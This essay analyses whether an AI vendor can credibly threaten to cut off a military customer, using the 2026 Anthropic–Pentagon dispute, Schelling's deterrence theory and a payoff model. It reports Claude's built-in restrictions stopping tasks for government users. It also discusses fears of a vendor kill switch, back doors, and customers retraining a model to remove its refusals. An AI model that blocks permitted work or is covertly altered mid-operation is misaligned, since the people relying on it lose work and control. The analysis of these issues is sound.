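# Can an AI vendor credibly threaten to cut off a military customer, and what would trigger a cutoff?

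## What a cutoff is and how the 2026 dispute began

Armed forces now use general-purpose AI models that private companies build and own to analyse intelligence, run simulations, write software and help plan operations. These companies (the vendors) often attach a usage policy, a contractual list of things the customer may not do with the model. Suppose a military intelligence unit relies on such a model, and the vendor suspects that the unit is using it to build files on large numbers of its own country's citizens, which the policy forbids. The vendor can ask the customer about it, tolerate it, or stop the service. Whether the unit's commanders have any reason to fear a stop depends on whether the vendor has the technical means and the contractual right to do it, how much of the unit's use the vendor can see, how sure it is of the violation, and what each side would lose.

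In 2026 a similar dispute reached the American courts. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for two purposes. The Department (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) dropped Anthropic as a supplier and formally labelled it a risk to national security. The customer made most of the open threats, so the case is an imperfect test of what a vendor can threaten, but it is very well documented because the lawsuits made private emails, policy terms and technical testimony public.

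### Five different acts

A cutoff is any act by a vendor that stops or withholds a service. The word covers at least five different acts, and people arguing about the dispute often switch between them.

1. Refusing a single request. The model, or a filter around it, declines one prompt and may well answer the next. Nobody at the vendor makes a decision at that moment, since the refusal comes from training or settings that the vendor fixed earlier. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into this in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which turned down some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to open up the model for the agency.

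2. Suspending one unit's access. The vendor closes the accounts of the group it suspects and leaves everybody else alone. To do this it has to be able to tell that unit from the others, and it has to control the log-in.

3. Withholding the next model version. The customer keeps the model it has, which goes on working exactly as before, and falls further behind with each release. The Pentagon minds about this. In an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary who runs it, called for the newest models to reach his forces within 30 days of public release and made this "a primary procurement criterion".

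4. Declining to renew, or to accept new terms. The vendor honours the existing bargain while it lasts and will not sign a different one.

5. Ending the contract. With a transition period of some months this gives the customer an expensive procurement problem. Without one, a tool that analysts used yesterday is gone this morning, possibly in the middle of an operation.

These acts differ greatly in speed and severity, and a vendor willing to do one may be unable or unwilling to do another. In February 2026 Anthropic declined new terms, but Pentagon officials were worried about something faster. A senior administration official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses, or if Claude might "unexpectedly block certain applications". The second complaint is about the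 model refusing requests, which could happen even if every executive at Anthropic wanted the operation to go ahead. Whether the vendor or the model stopped the work may not matter much to a commander who loses a tool halfway through a task, but it matters for deterrence because a vendor can only threaten actions it can choose to take.

### How a model reaches an analyst

A soldier or analyst who uses Claude usually has no dealings with Anthropic, which trains the model. A cloud provider, in the main case Amazon Web Services (AWS), supplies the computers it runs on. A prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract, builds the model into its own product. For Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks (closed government networks for secret information), the prime contractor was Palantir, a data-analysis company with a long record of military work. The analyst logs in to Palantir's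 product, which includes Claude as one of its components.

Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced this arrangement in November 2024. Axios reported in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that Claude would run inside a Palantir system hosted on AWS and rated Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security grade for cloud systems that hold secret data. SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) that Claude would be used to find patterns in very large bodies of data, review documents and prepare for time-sensitive operations. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), lists several other platforms through which staff can reach commercial models, including the Maven Smart System and an Army workspace powered by a company called Ask Sage.

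The vendor in the opening example already has a problem because the unit it suspects is another company's customer. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's part in putting Claude on Pentagon systems ends with providing the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The companies that run the platforms had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for military work. If a unit broke the policy, Anthropic would probably call Palantir first.

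### The usage policy and the two red lines

A usage policy is a promise by the customer, not a safeguard inside the model. Claude declines prompts because of its training or a filter, but it may still carry out a request that the policy forbids, so the restriction depends on the customer keeping its agreement not to ask. The district court described the policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit" which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

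Anthropic loosened this policy for government customers in stages. *Expanding access to Claude for government*, a 2024 announcement, let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic decides such exceptions case by case. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a page on its support site, lists factors including how well the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, how much independent oversight the agency is under, and how willing it is to keep talking to Anthropic. By January 2026, the version of the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

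The two red lines of the dispute, prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, stayed in place throughout. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly gave different kinds of reasons for them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law is out of date. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can automatically assemble them into a picture of any person's life, for the whole population. On this view, some of the surveillance Anthropic objects to is currently legal, so a contract that permits every lawful use would permit it.

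Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, was that current models are too unreliable. He accepted partially autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine, and said that fully autonomous ones may one day prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the models' reliability, but says it did not accept. The restriction on weapons could therefore loosen as models improve, though better models would also make the concern about surveillance more pressing.

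Neither line is clearly defined. The official who spoke to Axios complained of a considerable grey area around both, which seems fair whatever one thinks of the rest of the Pentagon's case. Anthropic permitted foreign intelligence work, and foreign intelligence files contain information about Americans. A weapon that waits two seconds for a human to object has a human in the loop in some sense. Anthropic argued in the negotiations that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, in which case a unit could cross the line without anyone deciding to. A vendor that intends to stop service over a breach must first decide what counts as one.

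### From the first contracts to the break

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, through contractors and cloud marketplaces. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions of Claude that Anthropic built for national security customers and that refuse fewer of those customers' requests. The government was evidently comfortable with Anthropic at this stage. Anthropic's usage restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

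In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. Press accounts of the dispute rely on this figure, which can mislead. Anthropic described the deal at the time as an agreement to develop prototypes. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, this was the company's first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office. Claude was already on classified networks through Palantir, so cancelling the $200 million agreement would not by itself have ended analysts' access to Claude there.

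The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for the whole department, and asked Anthropic to replace its usage policy with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. Later in 2025, by Anthropic's account, the Pentagon widened the demand to every existing and future deployment of Claude. A refusal would then put at risk the service Anthropic already provided, not just new business.

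From 4 December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the Pentagon's position to all AI vendors in a strategy memorandum. He ordered officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by early July) and said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Any agreement between Amodei and Michael now had to comply with that rule.

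The dispute became public in February, when officials told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and had asked in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, and said it had discussed no specific operation with the Pentagon and nothing beyond routine technical matters with its partners. Michael later told the district court about what appears to be the same episode, but he identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the military from using Claude in the raid. Neither side disputes that Amodei assured the Pentagon, before the break, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

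By this time the Pentagon was openly considering getting rid of Anthropic. Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems. One senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other vendors and that vendors would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, and would keep it from working with the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law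 that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to get Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had turned down what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer. But Anthropic said it was not walking away from negotiations, according to *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (O'Brien, 2026). Amodei wrote that he strongly preferred to keep serving the Pentagon with the two restrictions in place.

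Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon. He added that Anthropic had "better get their act together, and be helpful" in those months, or face civil and criminal consequences. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and said the company would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The customer had ended the relationship but required the vendor to keep the service running while it looked for a replacement. Around the same time, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

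The Pentagon made the formal designations in two letters dated 3 March, each under a different statute, which Anthropic received on the evening of 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's stated reasons included a fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the district court in California found one designation unlawful in August 2026, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, after which Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

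Anthropic had offered something close to the opposite of a sudden cutoff. Amodei repeatedly told the Pentagon, both in the private emails and in public, that Anthropic would help it move to another vendor if it wanted one. In his statement of 26 February, he promised a "smooth transition to another provider" without disruption to operations, and said that Claude would stay available on the terms Anthropic had proposed "for as long as required". The district court's account of the facts includes no announcement by Anthropic that it would switch Claude off during an operation. The closest thing to one is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to telephone in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Even if his account is accurate, Anthropic was reserving the right to refuse an exception, and a refusal would have left Claude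 running under its existing rules.

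## When a threat to cut off service deters misuse

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy during the Cold War, gave the classic account of how threats work. It applies fairly well to AI vendors because he mostly studied parties who can hurt each other but would both rather keep dealing.

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking something by brute force from coercing someone into choosing to give it up. A cutoff can work either way. If a vendor closes the accounts of a unit that is building files on its own citizens, the unit has to stop using the model for this, whatever its commanders think. If the commanders never start because they expect the vendor to close the accounts, the vendor has coerced them without having to act on its threat.

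Coercion works only if the target believes both that misbehaviour will bring the penalty and that good behaviour will avert it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" only works alongside the unspoken assurance "And if you stop I won't". A country that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first. Similarly, a military customer that expects to lose its model anyway has little reason to respect the usage policy, and a good reason to replace the vendor on its own schedule.

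Schelling also described a supplier coercing an army. In June 1945, French troops had occupied part of northern Italy that France hoped to annex, and the French announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. By Schelling's account, this worked because the French depended completely on those supplies and because withholding them was too passive an act to start a fight. The demand was also easy to understand, and meeting it would bring the supplies back. The French army was in no position to punish Truman, an advantage that no AI vendor has over the Pentagon.

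### What the customer weighs

Suppose the military unit is deciding whether to build its files. Five quantities matter:

- a, the chance that the vendor detects the misuse
- b, the chance that the vendor then cuts off service
- f, the chance that the vendor cuts off a customer that has behaved well
- L, what the customer loses in a cutoff
- G, what the customer gains from the misuse

If the unit goes ahead, it gains G and loses L with probability ab (a times b), so it can expect G − abL. If it behaves, it gains nothing and still loses L with probability f, so it can expect −fL. It will behave if the second figure is higher than the first, which after rearranging gives:

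(ab − f) × L > G

If a = 0.3, b = 0.5, f = 0.01, L = 20 and G = 2, which are illustrative values and not estimates, then (ab − f)L = (0.15 − 0.01) × 20 = 2.8. That exceeds G, so the threat deters the unit. If the armed force then signs up a second supplier, which reduces its loss from a cutoff by the first to 5, (ab − f)L falls to 0.7. The threat no longer deters the unit, even though the vendor is as watchful and determined as before.

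Changing the other numbers gives a sense of what matters, with G at 2 throughout:

| Case | a | b | f | L | (ab − f) × L | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 20 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Second supplier | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.7 | No |
| Second supplier, vendor certain to act | 0.3 | 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 1.45 | No |
| More cutoffs of innocent customers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 | 2.0 | No |
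| Vendor unlikely to act | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.4 | No |
| Milder penalty, vendor likely to act | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 8 | 2.08 | Yes |

Once there is a second supplier, even a vendor certain to act on any misuse it finds would still have to detect misuse more than 41% of the time to deter it. That may not be possible on a classified network.

The chance of an undeserved cutoff is small in every row, but raising it from one in a hundred to one in twenty cancels the deterrent. The increase probably does more harm than the formula implies, because a customer that fears an arbitrary cutoff can find a second supplier, which also lowers L. The Pentagon's supporters emphasized this fear. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backed the Pentagon, accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but objected to the operational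 uncertainty when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". This objection applies even if the vendor rarely uses that control.

The last row is the most encouraging for vendors because a milder penalty, such as suspending a single unit, can deter better than a drastic one if the customer finds it easier to believe. Suspending a unit also puts the loss on the people who gain from the misuse. The formula treats the customer as a single person, but the gain may go to one intelligence unit while the loss of a contract falls on the whole department. A commander who bears a hundredth of that loss may well go ahead. Threatening the whole contract can still work if it gives the department's leaders a reason to police their own units, though this is slower and depends on the leaders disapproving of the misuse.

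All of these quantities represent the customer's beliefs. If a unit thinks the vendor can't see what it does, then a is zero for deterrence, even if the vendor keeps logs. The formula assumes that the unit keeps all of G even when the vendor catches the unit. A quick cutoff would take away some of G, making deterrence slightly easier than the table suggests.

### Whether the vendor would go through with it

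Where does b come from? The usual way to solve a game played in stages is backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Here the vendor makes the last decision. It has announced its threat, the unit has ignored it, and the vendor has found out. By then it is too late to deter this particular misuse, so the vendor has to ask whether a cutoff is worth it on other grounds. It will go through with the threat if:

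value of stopping the misuse + gain in reputation > lost revenue + cost of retaliation

Reputation here includes the vendor's standing with its staff, the public and other customers, and any effect on the next unit that considers breaking the rules.

If the unit makes the same calculation and concludes that the right-hand side is larger, it will expect no cutoff, and b is zero. The left side of the unit's own condition is then −fL, which is negative, so the unit gains from misuse whether L is 20 or 2,000. A threat can therefore fail even against a customer that would be helpless without the model.

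Heavy dependence can even make the threat less believable. A customer that would suffer badly from a cutoff has more reason to punish the vendor for it, and a government has more ways to punish than most customers do. The vendor may also care about the people who would be hurt. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic's most important priority was to make sure soldiers and security experts did not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". If he meant it, Anthropic is less likely to impose a cutoff the more it would harm troops, and the Pentagon can infer this.

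A contract with a second supplier reduces what the vendor would gain from a cutoff, as well as what the customer would lose. If the unit can continue the same surveillance with a rival's model, cutting off service achieves little beyond ending the vendor's own involvement.

For its threat to be credible, Anthropic only has to prefer cutting off the unit to tolerating the misuse, even if the cutoff would hurt Anthropic more than it hurt the Pentagon. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on threats and promises, rejects the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the one who carries it out.

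Anthropic has cut off customers before. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop serving firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the $200 million ceiling on its direct agreement with the Pentagon. But those firms had little power to punish an American company, and Washington had good reason to welcome the cutoff. In the Pentagon case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic gave the court evidence that the government's response could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Those figures come from a litigant, and the Pentagon was responding to a refusal, not a cutoff, but they suggest that retaliation matters far more than lost revenue to the vendor's decision.

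If both sides knew all these values, b would be 0 or 1. The 0.5 in the worked example represents the customer's doubt about which kind of vendor it faces. To deter misuse, a vendor has to make the customer think a cutoff is more likely, or change its own situation so that it really would cut off service.

### Ways to make the threat believable

The simplest way to make a threat credible is to commit to it in public, so that backing down becomes embarrassing. Schelling's example was the Formosa resolution of 1955, in which Congress committed the United States to defend Taiwan. He argued that the resolution deliberately increased an existing obligation, because the country could no longer back out without an intolerable loss of prestige. AI vendors have made similar public commitments. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*, Anthropic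 declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the red lines. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines and adds that the company could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, though OpenAI did not expect this.

"Could" is a weak word for a threat because, as Schelling argued, the other side expects you to take the lenient reading of a vague commitment. The Soviets probably expected this when they let the Berlin Wall go up. Vagueness also invites what he called salami tactics, which he illustrated with a child who is told not to go in the water and starts by dangling his feet in it. A unit might begin with foreign intelligence files that happen to mention some Americans, then add those Americans' contacts, and keep expanding without taking any single step large enough to justify a cutoff. If somebody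 objects, the unit can call it a mistake, which is quite a good excuse under the surveillance clause that OpenAI published because the clause bars only intentional use.

Public promises work because people will notice if the vendor breaks them. On a classified network, few people would probably find out if the vendor discovered a customer's breach and did nothing. Anthropic's promises were also about what it would not agree to, and it never publicly promised to stop the service after a breach.

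A vendor can instead make enforcement automatic. In Schelling's example, tanks sent to control a riot threaten too much to be believed, so a mildly electric bumper that works automatically protects them better. The equivalent for a model is a filter that blocks forbidden requests without anyone having to decide. OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over its safety stack (the safeguards around the model), runs and updates the classifiers that check for violations, and has security-cleared staff involved in the deployment. The blogger thezvi reported in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government had agreed not to force the model to do tasks it refused.

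This seems to me to be mostly brute force in Schelling's sense.

A working filter prevents misuse even if the unit doesn't fear a cutoff, which helps when the threat of one is doubtful. But it works only while the vendor leaves it on, and a determined customer can press the vendor to relax it. It will also sometimes block legitimate work, and armed forces hold that against the vendor. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and counted this in the Pentagon's favour. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the court's opinion among the case documents.

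Reputation is the usual answer to the problem of the last decision. A vendor that expects to deal with many customers over many years may carry out a threat even when it loses more than it gains today, because future customers will see what it did. Schelling thought the United States had committed itself to defending so many places mainly for this reason. If it failed to react in one, the Soviets would not believe that it would react in another. He also thought that only a long record of keeping one's word could make assurances fully convincing, so a vendor needs a history of continuing to serve customers who follow the terms as well as one of punishing breaches.

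A reputation for carrying out threats is difficult to build with military customers, because there are few of them, breaches are secret, and a vendor known for cutting off armed forces will have trouble selling to them. The Pentagon also has a reputation to protect, and it deals with several vendors at once. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recalled that before the deadline an official had promised to make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand". The Pentagon then carried out its threat, and other vendors noticed. Altman, whose company gained from the break, called it "an extremely scary precedent" in an exchange that thezvi reproduced.

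Schelling also saw some use in unpredictability. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) has a chapter on randomising threats, and *The Art of Commitment* suggests that a country which can't defend every detail of a commitment might gain from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. This looks like a bad idea for an AI vendor, because occasional unreasonableness is what a commander fears from a supplier, and it raises f.

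Finally, the vendor can choose a threat that is easier to believe. Schelling observed that landlords rarely evict tenants by force, because turning off the water and electricity works just as well and is less likely to provoke violence. Withholding the next model version applies similar pressure, but the customer won't feel the loss for months and can use that time to replace the vendor.

### What the refusal of 26 February signalled

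A costly signal is an act that makes sense for someone who means what they say but would be too damaging for someone who is bluffing. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms looks like a good candidate. Amodei knew what the Pentagon had threatened to do if he refused, and a company that cared mainly about revenue would probably have signed. The refusal should therefore raise anyone's estimate of how much Anthropic values the two red lines compared with money and official favour. The increase should be smaller if Anthropic expected the courts to strike down the punishment, or thought that refusing would win it staff and customers elsewhere, since either belief would have reduced the losses it expected.

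Anthropic's stance on 26 February is much weaker evidence that it would stop a running service. Schelling distinguished deterrence, in which you take a position and leave the first move to the other side, from compellence, in which you start something yourself and must be able to keep it up until the other side gives way. On 26 February Anthropic held its position. Claude kept running under the existing terms, no analyst lost a tool, and the Pentagon had to decide whether to break off the relationship.

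A vendor that catches a unit misusing its model has to make the first move. It has to set a deadline and say what the unit must do by then, including whether it must delete the files as well as stop the misuse. The customer can dispute the vendor's evidence, whereas in February Anthropic had the Pentagon's demand in writing. If the cutoff interrupted an operation, people might die, which was never a likely result of declining to sign a contract.

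Anthropic's conduct after the refusal suggests that it was reluctant to interrupt service. According to thezvi, Amodei sent the Pentagon further edits to the draft agreement four minutes after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. On 5 March, after Anthropic had received the designation, Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition took and the government permitted. By then Anthropic had less to lose by stopping, because the Pentagon had already imposed much of the punishment, though Trump's threat of civil and criminal consequences still stood. thezvi, who had private sources, was also "very confident" that Anthropic never considered cancelling its contract over the raid that captured Maduro.

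This record doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it had proof that a unit had crossed a red line, since it did not think the raid had crossed one and its offer of 26 February kept both restrictions. But a commander estimating b from the record would see a vendor that accepts large losses rather than agree to something it objects to, and then works to keep the service running. The commander could reasonably believe a threat to refuse but not a threat to cut off service suddenly.

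### Leverage before signing

Deterrence may be the wrong way to think about preventing misuse. Before signing, a vendor can decline to supply the model until the terms are acceptable, without having to detect or prove misuse or interrupt anyone's service. After signing, it has to monitor a secretive customer and then cut off service, which might endanger soldiers. On this argument, a vendor should put all its effort into the contract rather than into threats.

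Anthropic's strongest move in the dispute was refusing to sign. OpenAI also obtained its restrictions by negotiating, and within days of the first deal it added language covering commercially purchased data about Americans. OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

But signing did not settle the terms for Anthropic, because the Pentagon reopened them, as thezvi stressed in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Anthropic argued that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same supply-risk designation as Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic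 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

A vendor's leverage before signing, like deterrence, depends on how badly the customer needs that particular vendor. The New York Times, in a passage quoted by thezvi, reported that the Pentagon had already reached a framework with OpenAI by the time Anthropic's deadline passed. Anthropic could still refuse, but it had less leverage because the Pentagon had an alternative.

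Duffy argued that OpenAI's only means of forcing the government to comply with its contract is the freedom to walk away, which Anthropic had also assumed it had. She granted that the technical limits OpenAI negotiated were significant. But where those limits fail, the contract's restrictions do little unless the customer expects some consequence for breaking them.

The two kinds of leverage overlap more than the objection implies, because a military customer keeps making new requests of the vendor. It wants each new model, it wants the service extended to new networks, and eventually it has to renew. The vendor can decline each request without switching anything off, just as it could before signing. A vendor that suspects misuse can most believably threaten to withhold the next version or let the contract lapse, and either would hurt the customer less, and more slowly, than a sudden cutoff.

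## Whether the vendor has the technical means to stop the service

To carry out any of these threats, a vendor must be able to stop the model from answering, or at least from improving. It can cut off an ordinary business customer just by closing an account, but its ability to cut off a military customer depends on whose computers the model runs on.

When an analyst types a question, software sends it to a server that holds the model's weights. The server uses these numbers, which training produced, to calculate an answer. Anyone who controls the log-in, the network connection or the server can interrupt this process. A company that trained the model and then handed over a copy controls none of them.

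### Three ways to run a model

In the simplest arrangement, the vendor runs the model on servers it controls. A military analyst's software sends each request with an access key. The vendor's server checks the key, a filter may screen the request, and the model answers. To cut off the analyst's unit, the vendor cancels the unit's key. This takes minutes, and the unit may not find out until a request fails. The vendor can also take milder steps, such as blocking one type of request or moving the unit to an older model. But it can single out the unit only if the unit has its own key. If a reseller sends requests from twenty agencies through one key, the vendor has to cut off all twenty or none, unless the reseller helps.

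The second arrangement is the one described earlier for Claude, in which a cloud provider or prime contractor runs the model inside a classified network. The vendor delivers a copy of the model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test. The provider then loads it onto servers inside the closed network, and the prime contractor connects it to the product that analysts use. Requests and answers do not pass through the vendor. The cloud provider could shut down the servers, the contractor could remove the model from its product, and the Pentagon could order either of them to do so. The vendor could only ask one of these companies to cut off what may be its most important customer, and that company would probably warn the Pentagon first.

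Whoever runs the platform can cut off a model quickly. After President Trump's order of 27 February, the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, announced that it had immediately blocked Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, told them it was suspending every Anthropic model on USAi, a platform they share. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed about a dozen such steps, most of them taken within a week. These were civilian systems. A classified platform that supports military operations would take longer to switch off safely because of the consequences for those operations, not because of the engineering.

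In the third arrangement, the armed force holds the weights itself. It may run the model in its own data centre or on an edge device, such as a laptop, vehicle or drone, that may have no network connection. The vendor cannot stop the model from running, but it can withdraw technical support and stop sending new versions. With enough expertise, the armed force can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

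| Who runs the model | Who can stop it | How fast | Warning to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, on its own servers | The vendor | Minutes | None, unless the vendor chooses to give it |
| A cloud provider or prime contractor, on a classified network | The provider, the contractor or the Pentagon | Hours once they agree, but the vendor may need weeks to persuade them | Likely |
| The customer, on its own servers or devices | The customer | The vendor cannot stop it | Does not arise |

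The times are rough estimates of what the technology allows, and contracts may slow things down a lot.

The Pentagon has reason to prefer the third arrangement, and it has been seeking more rights over the AI systems it buys. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes the Pentagon's approach to acquiring intellectual property in military AI as a conflicted strategy that relies on threats and punitive measures. Legal rights over a model are less useful without a copy of the weights, and a vendor that hands over both gives up most of its leverage over how the customer uses that version.

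### Whether Claude Gov had a kill switch

Claude Gov ran in the second arrangement, but the Pentagon at first described it as though Anthropic controlled the servers. In his memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the supply chain risk designation, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that the Pentagon had crossed a red line. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system). He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

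Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that a deployed Claude Gov model does not learn from use or change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it. Claude Gov has a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything.

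Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in Washington, also says that once a partner has deployed Claude for military operations, Anthropic cannot operate the classifiers or any other monitoring system that runs alongside the model. It says Anthropic can influence how the Pentagon's Claude behaves "only prior to operational deployment".

Even before deployment, the government has a chance to catch changes it dislikes. The cloud provider and the Pentagon run security tests on each new version of the model, give it prompts that imitate the work it will do, and compare its answers with baselines and with what people would say. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. The Pentagon then decides whether and when to deploy the model.

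The government's lawyers gave up most of Michael's claim over the following months. At a hearing on 24 March, according to S&P Global, they admitted they had no evidence that Anthropic could change a deployed model without the Pentagon's agreement, but said an audit was still under way. They argued that the danger lay in future updates. Judge Lin asked why a company that questioned how things work should be suspected of building "a kill switch". By the summer, the government no longer claimed in its written arguments that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. In her August ruling, Lin treated this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded", and added that the government did not claim its audit had found any wrongdoing.

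The appeal in Washington did not revive the kill switch issue. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the opinion against Anthropic, was willing to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time". He was more interested in whether anyone could predict what the model would do.

Anthropic very likely could not have stopped Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems without help from someone else. Its own statement that it had no off switch is weak evidence, because it had a strong motive to say so. But the Pentagon and its contractors control the computers, and people with access to them could look for an outside connection. A back door would also have been strong evidence for the government in two lawsuits, and its lawyers did not present one.

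In defending itself in court, Anthropic also disclosed that it could not carry out a sudden cutoff alone. The Pentagon's fear of a sudden cutoff and any hope that the red lines would deter misuse both depended on Anthropic having that ability. In the earlier calculation, b (the chance that the vendor cuts off service after detecting misuse) is therefore close to zero for this kind of cutoff, however much Anthropic cares about its red lines. The chance of an arbitrary cutoff, f, falls as well. A commander who understood the court record would have had little reason to fear that Anthropic would cut off Claude during an operation.

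Anthropic could still try to act through its partners. If it withdrew Palantir's permission to use Claude, Palantir might remove the model from its product, though whether it would have to depends on the contracts. The district court's findings apply only to models on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can much more easily cut off a government office that uses the ordinary commercial service, because safeguards there monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.

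### Whether OpenAI's design gives it a switch

OpenAI presented its February 2026 agreement as a technical improvement on arrangements like Anthropic's, saying that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies. It promised to deploy its models only in the cloud, not on edge devices, and to supply no models without safeguards. It would also run its own safeguards and involve security-cleared staff.

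Keeping the models off edge devices matters most for a cutoff, because nobody can remotely stop a model on a drone that has lost its connection. OpenAI gave a different reason for this restriction: fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. But the restriction also makes every use of the model depend on a server that somebody can switch off.

OpenAI may not be able to shut off its model, even though the deployment is cloud-only. Claude also ran in a cloud, on AWS servers, and Anthropic had no control over it after delivery. "Cloud-only" means that the model runs in a data centre, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify who owns the data centre or who has an administrator's password.

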